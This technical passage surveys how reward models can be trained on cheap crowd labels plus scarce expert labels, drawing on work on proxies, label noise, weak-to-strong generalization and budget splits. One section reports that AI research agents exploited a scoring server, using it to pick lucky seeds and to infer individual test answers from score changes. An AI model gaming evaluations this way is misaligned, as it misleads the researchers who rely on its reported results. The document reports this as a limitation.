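Only better labels can remove the systematic error, but the reward model doesn't have to learn everything from them. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) studies linear prediction when data is plentiful for a substitute outcome but scarce for the outcome that matters. For example, a travel site that recommends hotels records many clicks but few bookings, and customers click on expensive hotels that they are unlikely to book. In data from Expedia, a model of clicks and a model of bookings had nearly the same weights on everything except price.

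Bastani's estimator takes two steps. The first fits the cheap data alone. The second fits the scarce data while penalising every departure from the weights found in the first. Applied to crowd and expert labels, the second step would minimise

expert loss(w) + λ × Σ |wⱼ − wⱼ(crowd)|,

where j runs over the features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising absolute differences leaves most weights exactly where the crowd data put them and lets a few move a long way. With a very large λ the result is the crowd's model, and with λ = 0 it is the model that expert labels alone would produce.

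A simple correction needs few labels. Suppose the crowd-trained weights are right except for the one on length, and the developer knows this. On a close pair whose responses differ by two units of length, an expert label with 95% accuracy contributes 2² × 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.81 units of information about that weight. A hundred such labels estimate it with a standard error of 1/√81, or 0.11. If the crowd gave length a weight of 1 and the right value is 0, that is easily precise enough to correct the error. The same hundred labels would be far too few to estimate a thousand unknown weights.

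Usually the developer doesn't know which weights are wrong, so the estimator has to find them. Bastani shows that it needs expert observations in proportion to s² times a squared logarithm, where s is the number of features whose weights need correcting. Training on expert data alone requires a number proportional to d², where d is the total number of features. With 1,000 features, of which 10 need correcting, d²/s² is 10,000, but the logarithmic factor reduces the saving to something like 100- to 200-fold. The bounds have unspecified constants, so they indicate how the requirement grows rather than how many labels to buy. The first step also needs a very large amount of cheap data, more than the amount of expert data needed for expert-only training.

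Mixed training does worse in this setting. Bastani proves that giving the scarce observations extra weight in a pooled dataset improves on the better of the two single-source models by at most a constant factor, even with the best possible weighting. Averaging the two finished models has the same limit. Both methods are limited because a single weighting applies to every feature, so the model can't follow the crowd on tone and the experts on length.

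Bastani extends the guarantee to generalised linear models, which include the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score. Ordinary staged training also fits the crowd labels first, but it has no penalty on absolute differences. A short second stage keeps the weights close to their starting point overall while spreading the correction over every feature that differs within the expert pairs. A developer who just continues training on expert labels therefore can't count on Bastani's guarantee. In a related approach to hand-written reward functions, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the original function and use human preferences to learn a term to add to it.

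The correction from non-expert to expert preferences also has to be simple, which depends on the annotators as well as the algorithm. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives sufficient conditions for a policy to learn from many non-expert preferences followed by a few expert ones. In its example, a student doctor groups patients the way an experienced doctor does but sometimes makes the wrong recommendation for a group. The student attributes recurring morning headaches to stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a test because the cause could be a tumour. The policy can learn the grouping from the student's many prescriptions, and a few expert ones are then enough to correct the recommendation for each group.

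Zhu and colleagues don't expect crowd workers without medical training to meet these conditions, and the potassium example shows what goes wrong. A layperson may recommend the salt substitute both to a healthy adult and to a patient who takes ramipril, while a pharmacist would recommend it only to the healthy adult. A correction based on the layperson's verdicts alone can't separate the two cases, because the verdicts are identical. It would need a feature for the drug interaction, which the reward model can get from the original language model or from expert labels. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so crowd labels that violate them could still help, though without a guarantee.

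### Which weights the expert pairs can move

In a linear reward model the score is a weighted sum of features, r = w · f. Let Δ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. A step of gradient descent on one pair changes the weights by

η × (1 − σ(w · Δ)) × Δ,

where η is the learning rate. Every update is a multiple of the Δ for some training pair, so training can change the weights only in directions in which the paired responses differ. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, start from the equivalent fact about linear classifiers, whose gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs.

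Suppose the only features are correctness and length, and training on crowd labels has given each a weight of 1. A correct answer then scores 1 point lower than a wrong answer that is two units longer, because it gains 1 point for correctness but loses 2 for length.

If the developer then trains on expert pairs whose answers are equally long, Δ is (1, 0) in every pair and the length weight stays at 1. The correct short answer outscores the longer one only once the correctness weight exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update per pair and experts who are always right, reaching that weight takes about 570 pairs. Overcoming a length difference of five units takes about 15,000 pairs, because the updates shrink as the model assigns a higher probability to the expert's verdict. Each further unit of correctness weight eventually requires almost three times as many pairs as the previous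 one.

Occasional expert mistakes limit how large the correctness weight can grow. If experts choose the correct answer 95% of the time, the weight settles at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A wrong answer three units longer then still scores higher than a correct one, and more expert labels on equally long answers won't change that. A model that started from weights of zero and saw only these expert pairs would avoid this lock-in because it would never acquire a length weight.

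Now suppose that in every expert pair the correct answer is two units shorter than the wrong one, so Δ is (1, −2). Starting from (1, 1), the weights lose two units of length weight for each unit of correctness weight they gain. At the same learning rate, they reach (1.2, 0.6) after about 33 pairs. The two answers then tie, since 1.2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, and any further training on these pairs puts the correct answer ahead. Fixing the same error takes about 33 pairs instead of 570 because these pairs lower the length weight, which was the weight that was wrong.

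Expert labels can make this error worse. If correct answers in the expert data tend to be longer, perhaps because careful writers explain more, Δ looks like (1, 2) and each update increases both weights. The labels are accurate, but the data don't separate the value of correctness from the value of length. When the expert budget is limited, it is therefore important to choose carefully which pairs the experts label.

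### When the first stage disappears

If the loss on the final dataset has a single minimum and training continues until it converges, the result depends only on that dataset, so a crowd stage before the expert stage has no lasting effect. Suppose the experts choose the correct answer 95% of the time, and the correct answer is two units longer in half the pairs and two units shorter in the other half. The loss on these labels has a single minimum, at a correctness weight of 2.94 and a length weight of 0. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches that point from any starting weights, including (1, 1) and (0, 0). Likewise, if the crowd stage came last and its loss had a single minimum, training to convergence would erase the effect of the expert stage.

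The loss has a single minimum when two conditions hold. First, the pairs must differ in every direction in which the weights can move, which the equally long answers did not. Second, the labels must be inconsistent enough that no set of weights ranks every pair as labelled. Without such inconsistency, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the influence of the starting point fades only slowly.

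Developers rarely train to convergence, though. They often make a single pass over the data, with a small learning rate to avoid damaching what the model has already learned. Starting from (1, 1), one pass over 500 of these expert pairs reduces the length weight to about 0.06 with a learning rate of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight is still about 0.7, and a correct answer two units shorter than a wrong one still scores about a quarter of a point lower. Both runs use the same labels and move towards the same minimum. Early stopping has the same effect as a small learning rate, because both limit how far the weights move.

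This dependence on order can be useful when the crowd-trained weights are mostly right and the expert set is small, because a short second stage protects the weights from the noise in a few hundred labels. But a short second stage also preserves the error if an important weight is badly wrong. The developer has to choose how far to let the weights move, much as a user of Bastani's method has to choose λ.

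A deep reward model has no such guarantee of a single minimum. Its features change during training, and many settings of its weights can fit the expert labels equally well while scoring new responses differently. The crowd stage may therefore influence which of these settings the expert stage reaches, even if training continues to convergence. How much of that influence persists has to be measured in trained networks.

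### Deep networks learn the common pattern first

Theory makes some predictions about when deep networks learn from wrong labels. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after replacing 40% of the labels at random. The network first learned to predict the true class, even for many of the mislabelled photographs, and later memorised the wrong labels.

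They prove that the same thing happens in a linear classifier with about as many dimensions as examples, so it isn't unique to deep networks. Suppose there are 100 similar examples, 80 with correct labels and 20 with flipped ones. At the start, the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5, and each label pulls on it with a force of 0.5. The correct labels pull with a total force of 40 and the wrong ones pull the other way with 10, so the model moves towards the correct class. When it gives that class a probability of 0.8, the correct labels pull with 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the wrong ones with 20 × 0.8 = 16. A model with only features common to all 100 examples would stop there. A large network can also use details specific to each example, such as an odd patch of background, to fit the wrong labels one at a time.

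Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, explain how label errors cancel out early in neural network training. Similar inputs produce gradients that point in similar directions, and flipping a label reverses its gradient, so the gradients from correct labels cancel those from wrong labels as long as correct labels are in the majority. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the error on clean test data fell at first, then rose again once the network began to fit the wrong labels.

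*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the analysis to a two-layer network that learns its own features. Each training example consists of a signal that indicates its true class and a patch of random noise. By the end of the first stage of training, the network classifies every example by its true class, including those with flipped labels. In the second stage, it fits some of the flipped labels by memorising their noise patches. On test examples that contain noise from the training set, its error rate is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. Stopping after the first stage avoids this. Discarding the examples with a high loss at that point also works, because they are the mislabelled ones.

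Reward models usually train for a single pass over the data, which gives them much of this protection automatically. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data* that in the first pass, each example is new to the model and random labels average out to zero. They slow learning down but don't pull it in a consistent direction. When the model sees the same examples again, it can start to fit individual wrong labels, and whether further passes help or harm depends on the share of wrong labels.

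All of these analyses assume that wrong labels are random, or depend at most on the class. A systematic error reverses the conclusion. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one answer is longer by one unit, and that the longer answer is correct in 75 pairs. A crowd that always chooses the longer answer is then 75% accurate. Starting from weights of zero, each label again pulls with a force of 0.5, so the total pull is 100 × 0.5 = 50 on the length weight and (75 − 25) × 0.5 = 25 on the correctness weight. The model therefore learns to reward length twice as fast as correctness from the first update. If the crowd had made its 25 errors at random on the same pairs, its accuracy and the pull on correctness would have been the same, but the pull on length would have been only about 12.5, all of it because longer answers are more often correct in these data.

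Stopping early doesn't help when the crowd favours longer answers, because the model learns that error first. Discarding examples with a high loss is worse. Once the model rewards length, the crowd's wrong labels fit its predictions and have a low loss. If the data also include some expert labels, those that favour a shorter answer have the highest loss, so the filter would remove the labels that could correct the error.

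Memorisation may also be a problem in the expert stage. For a crowd-trained network, a few hundred expert labels that contradict the crowd are much like the flipped labels in these experiments. Repeated training on them could make the network memorise those pairs without reducing the weight it gives to length in general. Its accuracy would then rise on the expert training pairs but stay low on a gold set of similar but unseen pairs.

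## Weak-to-strong experiments with cheap labels alone

A strong language model may have already learned that combining ACE inhibitors with extra potassium is dangerous, even if the people who label its answers don't know this. The model might then learn the task from their labels without learning their mistakes. This is the hope behind weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. The better this works, the fewer errors are left to correct with expert labels.

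*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the standard experiment. A small language model replaces the human annotators, so the experiment is quick and works for any task with known answers. The researchers finetune the small model on correct labels for half of the data and have it label the other half. They then finetune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels. They also finetune a second copy of the large model on correct labels, and its performance serves as the ceiling for the student.

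The standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

For example, Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had GPT-2 supervise a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on a set of science questions. The supervisor's accuracy was 64.7%, the student's 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, so the student recovered 13.2 / 28.7 = 46% of the gap, a PGR of 0.46. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is less accurate.

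### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues used supervisors and students from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets converted to binary classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Even students with very weak supervisors recovered more than 20%.

In chess, the student had to find the best first move in a puzzle. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate models helped in chess, though not in reward modelling. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning.

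That last result matters to a developer whose model is already more accurate on medical questions than the annotators are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in mathematics. A model that scored 56.7% on a competition test fell to about 50% after being trained to imitate a smaller model that scored 51.3%.

Reward models gave the poorest results. Burns and colleagues used comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models, and students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was close to them in size. Burns and colleagues do not establish why. One possibility is that pretraining teaches a model which scientific claims are true but not which of two acceptable answers OpenAI's annotators would prefer, so the student has less knowledge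 of its own to rely on.

Before training the student on preferences, Burns and colleagues finetuned it to predict the text of both good and bad responses, without telling it which ones people had preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the PGR reached 30% to 40%.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Stopping training early often gave the best accuracy. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose at first but started falling well before the end of the first pass over the data. Training for a single pass protects a model from random label errors, but a weak supervisor's errors follow patterns, so the student keeps learning the same mistakes from new examples.

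Stopping training at the best moment added about 5 percentage points to the PGR for reward models and 15 for language tasks. Burns and colleagues describe this as cheating because they needed correct labels to find that moment. Using agreement with the weak labels to choose when to stop captured only about a third of the benefit on language tasks. But a developer who plans to buy expert labels can set some aside to decide when to end the crowd stage, as long as they evaluate the final model on a separate gold set.

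Filtering the labels did little. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. They also trained models only on easy examples with perfectly correct labels. In chess, this improved average play but not play on hard puzzles. In language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the rest. Restricting a crowd to questions it can answer may therefore be safe in some subjects, but it may not teach the model much about the hard cases.

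How much a student improves on its labels depends on the kind of errors they contain as well as the number. In one test, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's features. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced those labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to a weak classifier's labels, the student recovered roughly the weak classifier's accuracy, which means it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

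Another experiment used labels that were deliberately made wrong on the longest prompts. Student models learned this pattern much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. A crowd's preference for long answers depends on the length of the response rather than the prompt, but it is probably about as easy to learn.

### Letting the student disagree

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own verdict. The student trains towards a mixture of two answers:

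target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict.

The student's verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with the cutoff set so that half of each batch rounds to 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the supervisor gives a false claim a 0.7 chance of being true and the student gives it 0.2. Ordinary training uses 0.7 as the target, which is 0.5 above the student's estimate, so it pushes the student towards the mistake. With the confidence loss at full strength, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, which is 0.025 below the student's estimate, so training pushes the student slightly away from the mistake. The confidence loss also preserves the student's answer in the same way when the student is wrong and the supervisor is right.

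With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when Lang, Huang and Li had GPT-2 supervise the Qwen model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the confidence loss lowered the PGR from 4% with ordinary training to −11%. With a better supervisor on the same questions, it raised the PGR from 18% to 33%.

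Their own method uses the student's labels more selectively. A classifier predicts whether the student can answer each question correctly, and the student's label replaces the supervisor's only where the classifier is confident. For the other questions, the method blends the weak label with the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this recovered 15% of the gap on BoolQ and 65% on the science questions. However, they trained the classifier on correct answers from another dataset, so the method needs more than cheap labels. A developer would first have to test whether a classifier trained on, say, school science can predict which questions about drug interactions a model can answer correctly.

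### A new readout on weakly trained features

One experiment by Burns and colleagues bears directly on lock-in. They wanted to know whether finetuning on weak labels damages a model's features or only the way the model uses them. On a subset of the language tasks, they compared the following ways of using correct labels, where the readout is a linear classifier on the model's final activations:

| Training | Average accuracy |
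|---|---|
| Freeze the original model and fit a readout on correct labels | 72% |
| Finetune the whole model on weak labels, freeze it, then fit a new readout on correct labels | 78% |
| Finetune the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

The second method did 6 points better than the first, closing 60% of the gap between the first method and the third. If the weak labels had wiped out the features that the tasks require, it should have done worse. Training on weak labels made the correct answer easier for a linear readout to find. The second method also clearly beat a model that trained on weak labels and kept the readout it learned from them.

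This is evidence against the first form of lock-in, in which cheap labels destroy the needed feature or prevent it from forming. It fits the second form, in which the feature is there but the readout doesn't use it properly. Refitting the readout can repair much of the damage. The remaining 4 points could be due to lost features, or just to a linear readout being unable to do everything that full finetuning can. Continuing to finetune the whole model on correct labels would help distinguish these explanations.

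The averages could hide lock-in on rare cases. A model could lose its knowledge of drug interactions and still improve on average, because few questions depend on it. We also can't tell from these figures how many correct labels the new readout needs, which matters for the third form of lock-in. Part of the 6-point gain may have come from practice with the task format, and a control run on unrelated or random labels would show how much. The tasks were classification problems rather than preference pairs, and the labeling mistakes came from a small model. Even so, a developer who has finished a crowd stage can try a new readout at little expense before concluding that the model's features are ruined.

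### Why a student can beat its supervisor

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains why a student model trained to copy its supervisor can avoid some of the supervisor's mistakes. The student tends to treat similar examples alike, so if most labels in a group of similar examples are correct, it tends to learn the correct label for the whole group, just as it does when errors are random. To copy the mistakes, the student would have to distinguish the wrongly labelled examples from similar ones that are labelled correctly.

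The theory's main condition, called expansion, requires wrongly labelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases or examples with similar internal representations. If a set above a minimum size contains a given fraction of the wrongly labelled examples in its class, its neighbours must include more than c times that fraction of the correctly labelled examples. When this condition holds and the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, its true error can't be large unless it also disagrees with many of the weak labels.

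The theory fails when the student can fit the supervisor's mistakes with no extra difficulty. In one example, a rule labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two, match every label and learn nothing else. But a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, became more accurate than the rule.

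Laypeople's advice about salt substitutes can violate the condition in two ways. If the model groups together all questions from patients who take ACE inhibitors, nearly every crowd label in the group may be wrong, leaving few correct labels to offset the errors. If it groups these patients with healthy adults instead, the labels for the healthy adults are correct but train the model to recommend potassium to everyone. A random misclick on either kind of question would do far less harm, because most of the surrounding labels would contradict it.

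In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) use this theory to choose training data for a reward model that scores steps of biological reasoning. They group the steps by whether several automatic labellers agree on a step and on others similar to it. By balancing the training data across these groups, they trained a competitive model on fewer weakly labelled steps. But agreement can't expose a mistake that all the labellers share, so the method would probably not flag the potassium advice.

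### What the student must already know

If the student corrects its supervisor using its own features, it must first learn those features in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of two language models saved at successive points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They froze each version and trained a linear readout on preference labels from a model with about a billion parameters.

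Early pretraining checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, could not outperform their supervisor. Accuracy then rose as pretraining continued and eventually levelled off. Checkpoints in which a linear probe could already separate good from bad responses also learned better from weak labels. The correlation is very strong in one setting (an R² of about 0.90), but this is less surprising given that the probe and the student were both linear readouts on the same frozen features.

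Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which the student begins close enough to the right answer for training to pull it closer. Their bound on the remaining error includes the term

2φ² / μ²,

where φ measures the supervisor's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training on correct labels would pull the student towards the truth. More weak labels don't shrink this term, and doubling the bias quadruples it. Good pretraining therefore makes it possible to beat the supervisor but doesn't remove the supervisor's influence.

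Whether the student beats its supervisor also depends on the mix of examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer, except in a minority of examples. In preference data, that feature could be length, and the minority would be the pairs whose better answer is shorter. In the paper's model, the student always beats its supervisor, given enough labels, if the minority is equally common in the data that trained the supervisor and the data that the supervisor labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

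A similar problem could arise when people learn from everyday questions that longer answers are usually better and then label medical questions, where the mix may be different. Experiments on image datasets supported the theory. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, gave consistent improvements. This retraining could be risky for a crowd-trained reward model, because the model may be most confident where the longer answer won.

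### Reward models on unfamiliar data

A reward model has to score answers unlike those in its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families.

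On the dataset used for training, ordinary weak-label students beat their supervisors in nine of twelve cases. All three failures involved Qwen. Some recovery rates were far higher than the 10% that OpenAI found, but the gaps between the weak and strong models were small. For one Llama pair, the student recovered 99% of a gap of only about 3 percentage points. In one Qwen case, the gap was under a tenth of a point, so a gain of 0.8 points produced a PGR of around 1,000%. When a weak and a strong model do almost equally well with correct labels, the gain in accuracy is more informative than the PGR.

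Le and colleagues emphasise how fragile the gains are on unfamiliar data, but the ordinary student was still more accurate than its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets. On average, its accuracy in these tests was 6.4 points below the ceiling, compared with 1.0 on the source dataset. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 remained even when the student trained on the source dataset's own labels.

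Buying better labels for the same pairs would therefore have solved only a small part of this problem. The rest came from differences between the datasets, such as their prompts, response styles and labelling rules. But not all of the datasets' own labels are expert judgments. UltraFeedback's, for example, come from an AI model, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much pharmacists would have added.

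Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels draws the model's features towards one dataset and away from the more general knowledge it had before. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises changes in those features:

loss = weak-label loss + λ × distance from the original hidden states.

The distance is the average squared difference between the student's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original model, measured on the tokens of the two responses. For Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, the gains over the supervisor, in percentage points, were as follows:

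| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes in the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

On the two unfamiliar datasets, every method that limited how much the model changed did better than ordinary training, which suggests that weak labels can overwrite something useful. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the readout experiment, where weak labels improved the features, because Burns and colleagues tested the new readout on the same tasks that the weak labels came from. Features can become clearer for one dataset while becoming less useful for others. Le and colleagues caution that they haven't shown changed features to be the only cause. ANCHOR also has failures, such as the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, which was 2.6 points less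 accurate than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

### AI agents look for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic had nine Claude agents design and run experiments in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The training labels were for pairs of chat responses, and the tests included pairs from other datasets. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

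One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak label as evidence to weigh against the strong model's own opinion. It asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on pairs of that kind and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives the short answer a 0.8 chance of being better, while the supervisor picks the long one and is right 60% of the time on such pairs. The new probability for the short answer is

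(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73,

so the corrected label still favours the short answer. The method trains the student on these labels and then repeats the estimate with the student's improved predictions.

The agents had help that a developer with only cheap labels would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. This let them use the correct labels to choose among methods and even to pick lucky random seeds. Some agents also worked out individual test answers from changes in the score.

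Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the human-tuned result was about half as high. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where the strong model's untrained judgments were much less reliable.

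When Anthropic tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the base model's weak preferences between the responses. They asked it only for an immediate choice of A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. Correcting cheap labels this way requires a model that has its own preferences between responses and can express them.

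### Are a crowd's mistakes harder to overcome?

In all of these experiments, the cheap labels came from models or other automatic methods. The main objection, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a large model may find human mistakes much easier to imitate than a small model's. It was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it can probably predict what a layperson would say about salt, but that training gave it far less reason to learn what GPT-2 would get wrong. Results with small supervisors may therefore overstate how well training on crowd labels would work.

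Two of their findings support this worry. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because those mistakes were harder for them to imitate. When Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by including the supervisor's label in every prompt, the improvement almost vanished. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

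That test is extreme, since real questions don't come with the crowd's answer printed in them. In milder tests with errors that were easy to imitate, the confidence loss sometimes still helped. Burns and colleagues cared most about how people can supervise models that surpass all human experts. They worried that their students' pretraining data had contained the right answers, whereas nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to train on. (In a partial check, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a model pretrained on unlabeled images, and the student reached 64.2%.) A developer comparing crowds with pharmacists could realistically have a student whose pretraining data contained the right answers, which may give it an advantage over the crowd, because expert knowledge about ramipril is in textbooks and on the NHS website.

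In the earlier comparisons of AI judges, models given a detailed rubric agreed more with the experts, while Jha's models, which gave only an overall preference, agreed slightly more with the crowd. Crowd preference labels also record overall judgments, so training on them may well elicit what the model has learned about popular taste rather than about medicine.

Burns and colleagues left experiments with human supervisors to future work and suggested using labels from eight- or nine-year-olds. MultiPref would allow a more relevant test because it has crowd and expert labels for the same pairs. Researchers could train one strong model on the crowd labels and another on the expert labels, then compare them on the 265 or so held-out pairs for which the crowd workers unanimously chose one response and the experts unanimously chose the other. If the crowd-trained model matched the experts' choices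 nearly as often as the expert-trained one, the crowd's mistakes would be no harder to overcome than a small model's. If it mostly matched the crowd's choices, the recovery rates from small supervisors would be a poor guide to training on crowd labels.

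## Experiments that train on cheap labels first and better labels second

Most developers can afford some expert labels as well as cheap ones, and have to decide how many cheap labels to give up for each expert label. Mallen and Belrose (2024) ran the experiment closest to this decision in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using a small model's labels in place of crowd labels and known answers in place of expert labels.

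### Splitting a budget between weak and correct labels

The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether a sentence sensibly continues the description of an event. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the weak labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model trained first on these and then on correct labels for other questions. Each stage ended when the model stopped improving on held-out labels. These held-out labels also counted towards the budget. A correct label cost 1 unit and a weak label 0.10. The prices are hypothetical, so only their ratio matters.

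The best way to spend the money depended on how much there was. Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes:

- *Quantity-dominant.* The budget is too small to buy a useful number of correct labels, or even all the weak labels that would still help. Every unit should go to weak labels.
- *Mixed.* The budget covers enough weak labels for the model to learn nearly all it can from them, but not enough correct labels to do the job alone. The best plan is to buy many weak labels and spend the rest on correct ones.
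- *Quality-dominant.* The budget covers enough correct labels to train the model almost to convergence, and weak labels are a waste of money.

The table gives the best split at four budgets, averaged over three tasks. The label counts in the last column follow from the budget and the weak share, so they are approximate.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | What the budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
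| 65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 1,200 weak, 135 correct |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 correct |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,097 correct |

The shares are proportions of labels, not of money. At a budget of 257, nine in ten labels are weak, but they account for slightly less than half of the spending. At 1,025, weak labels account for about 4% of the spending. The split at 1,025 is uncertain because accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs. In a similar comparison over five tasks, the best use of 1,024 units was to buy only correct labels.

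We can work out how much the weak stage helped from a second set of results, in which weak labels cost 0.50. In those results, the best accuracy at a budget of 257 was 63%. The options included buying no weak labels, so correct labels alone can't have reached more than about 63% at that budget. Staged training reached 77% with roughly half as many correct labels. At a budget of 1,025, correct labels alone reached 80%, and adding a weak stage made little difference.

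This is evidence against the third form of lock-in, in which cheap labels increase the number of correct labels that a model needs. When correct labels were scarce, the weak stage greatly reduced that number. However, the results can't rule out harm at a budget of 4,097. Weak labels might have harmed the model there, or they might just have been less useful than the correct labels that the same money would have bought.

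Some of the benefit of the weak stage probably came from the model learning what the task was. Mallen and Belrose also put two solved examples in every prompt. At a budget of 257, training on correct labels alone then reached 73%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the best staged result stayed at 77%. The advantage of the weak stage shrank from at least 14 points to about 4. The results depended heavily on the quality of the finetuning labels but hardly at all on whether the examples in the prompt had correct labels. A developer whose model doesn't yet understand the labelling task could therefore try a better prompt before paying for a crowd stage.

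### Larger models and missing comparisons

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with larger models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The weak labels came from an older OpenAI model and were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter Llama's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's finetuning service accepted, so weak labels had nothing left to add.

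The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is imperfect because OpenAI had already trained that model to answer questions, and the company's finetuning service may use methods that the researchers couldn't copy for Llama. The results still suggest that the mixed regime occurs at smaller budgets as models improve. If a current model already knows how ACE inhibitors interact with potassium, a few dozen pharmacists' labels might be enough to make a reward model use that knowledge. Teaching it which of two sound answers the pharmacists prefer could take many more.

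The experiment is easier than the task a developer faces in several ways. It had no human annotators and no preference pairs. The weak model had trained on 8,000 correct labels, which at the experiment's prices would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. That training taught it the right task, though it still made mistakes. A crowd annotator may in effect answer a different question, such as which response looks more thorough.

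Training always used weak labels first and correct labels second. The results show that buying both kinds can be worthwhile, but mixing them or reversing the order might have worked just as well. We could find out only from comparisons that change nothing but the order. Mallen and Belrose did vary which questions received correct labels, and choosing those on which the model was least certain raised accuracy at 257 from 77% to 79%.

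### When good labels make the cheap stage unnecessary

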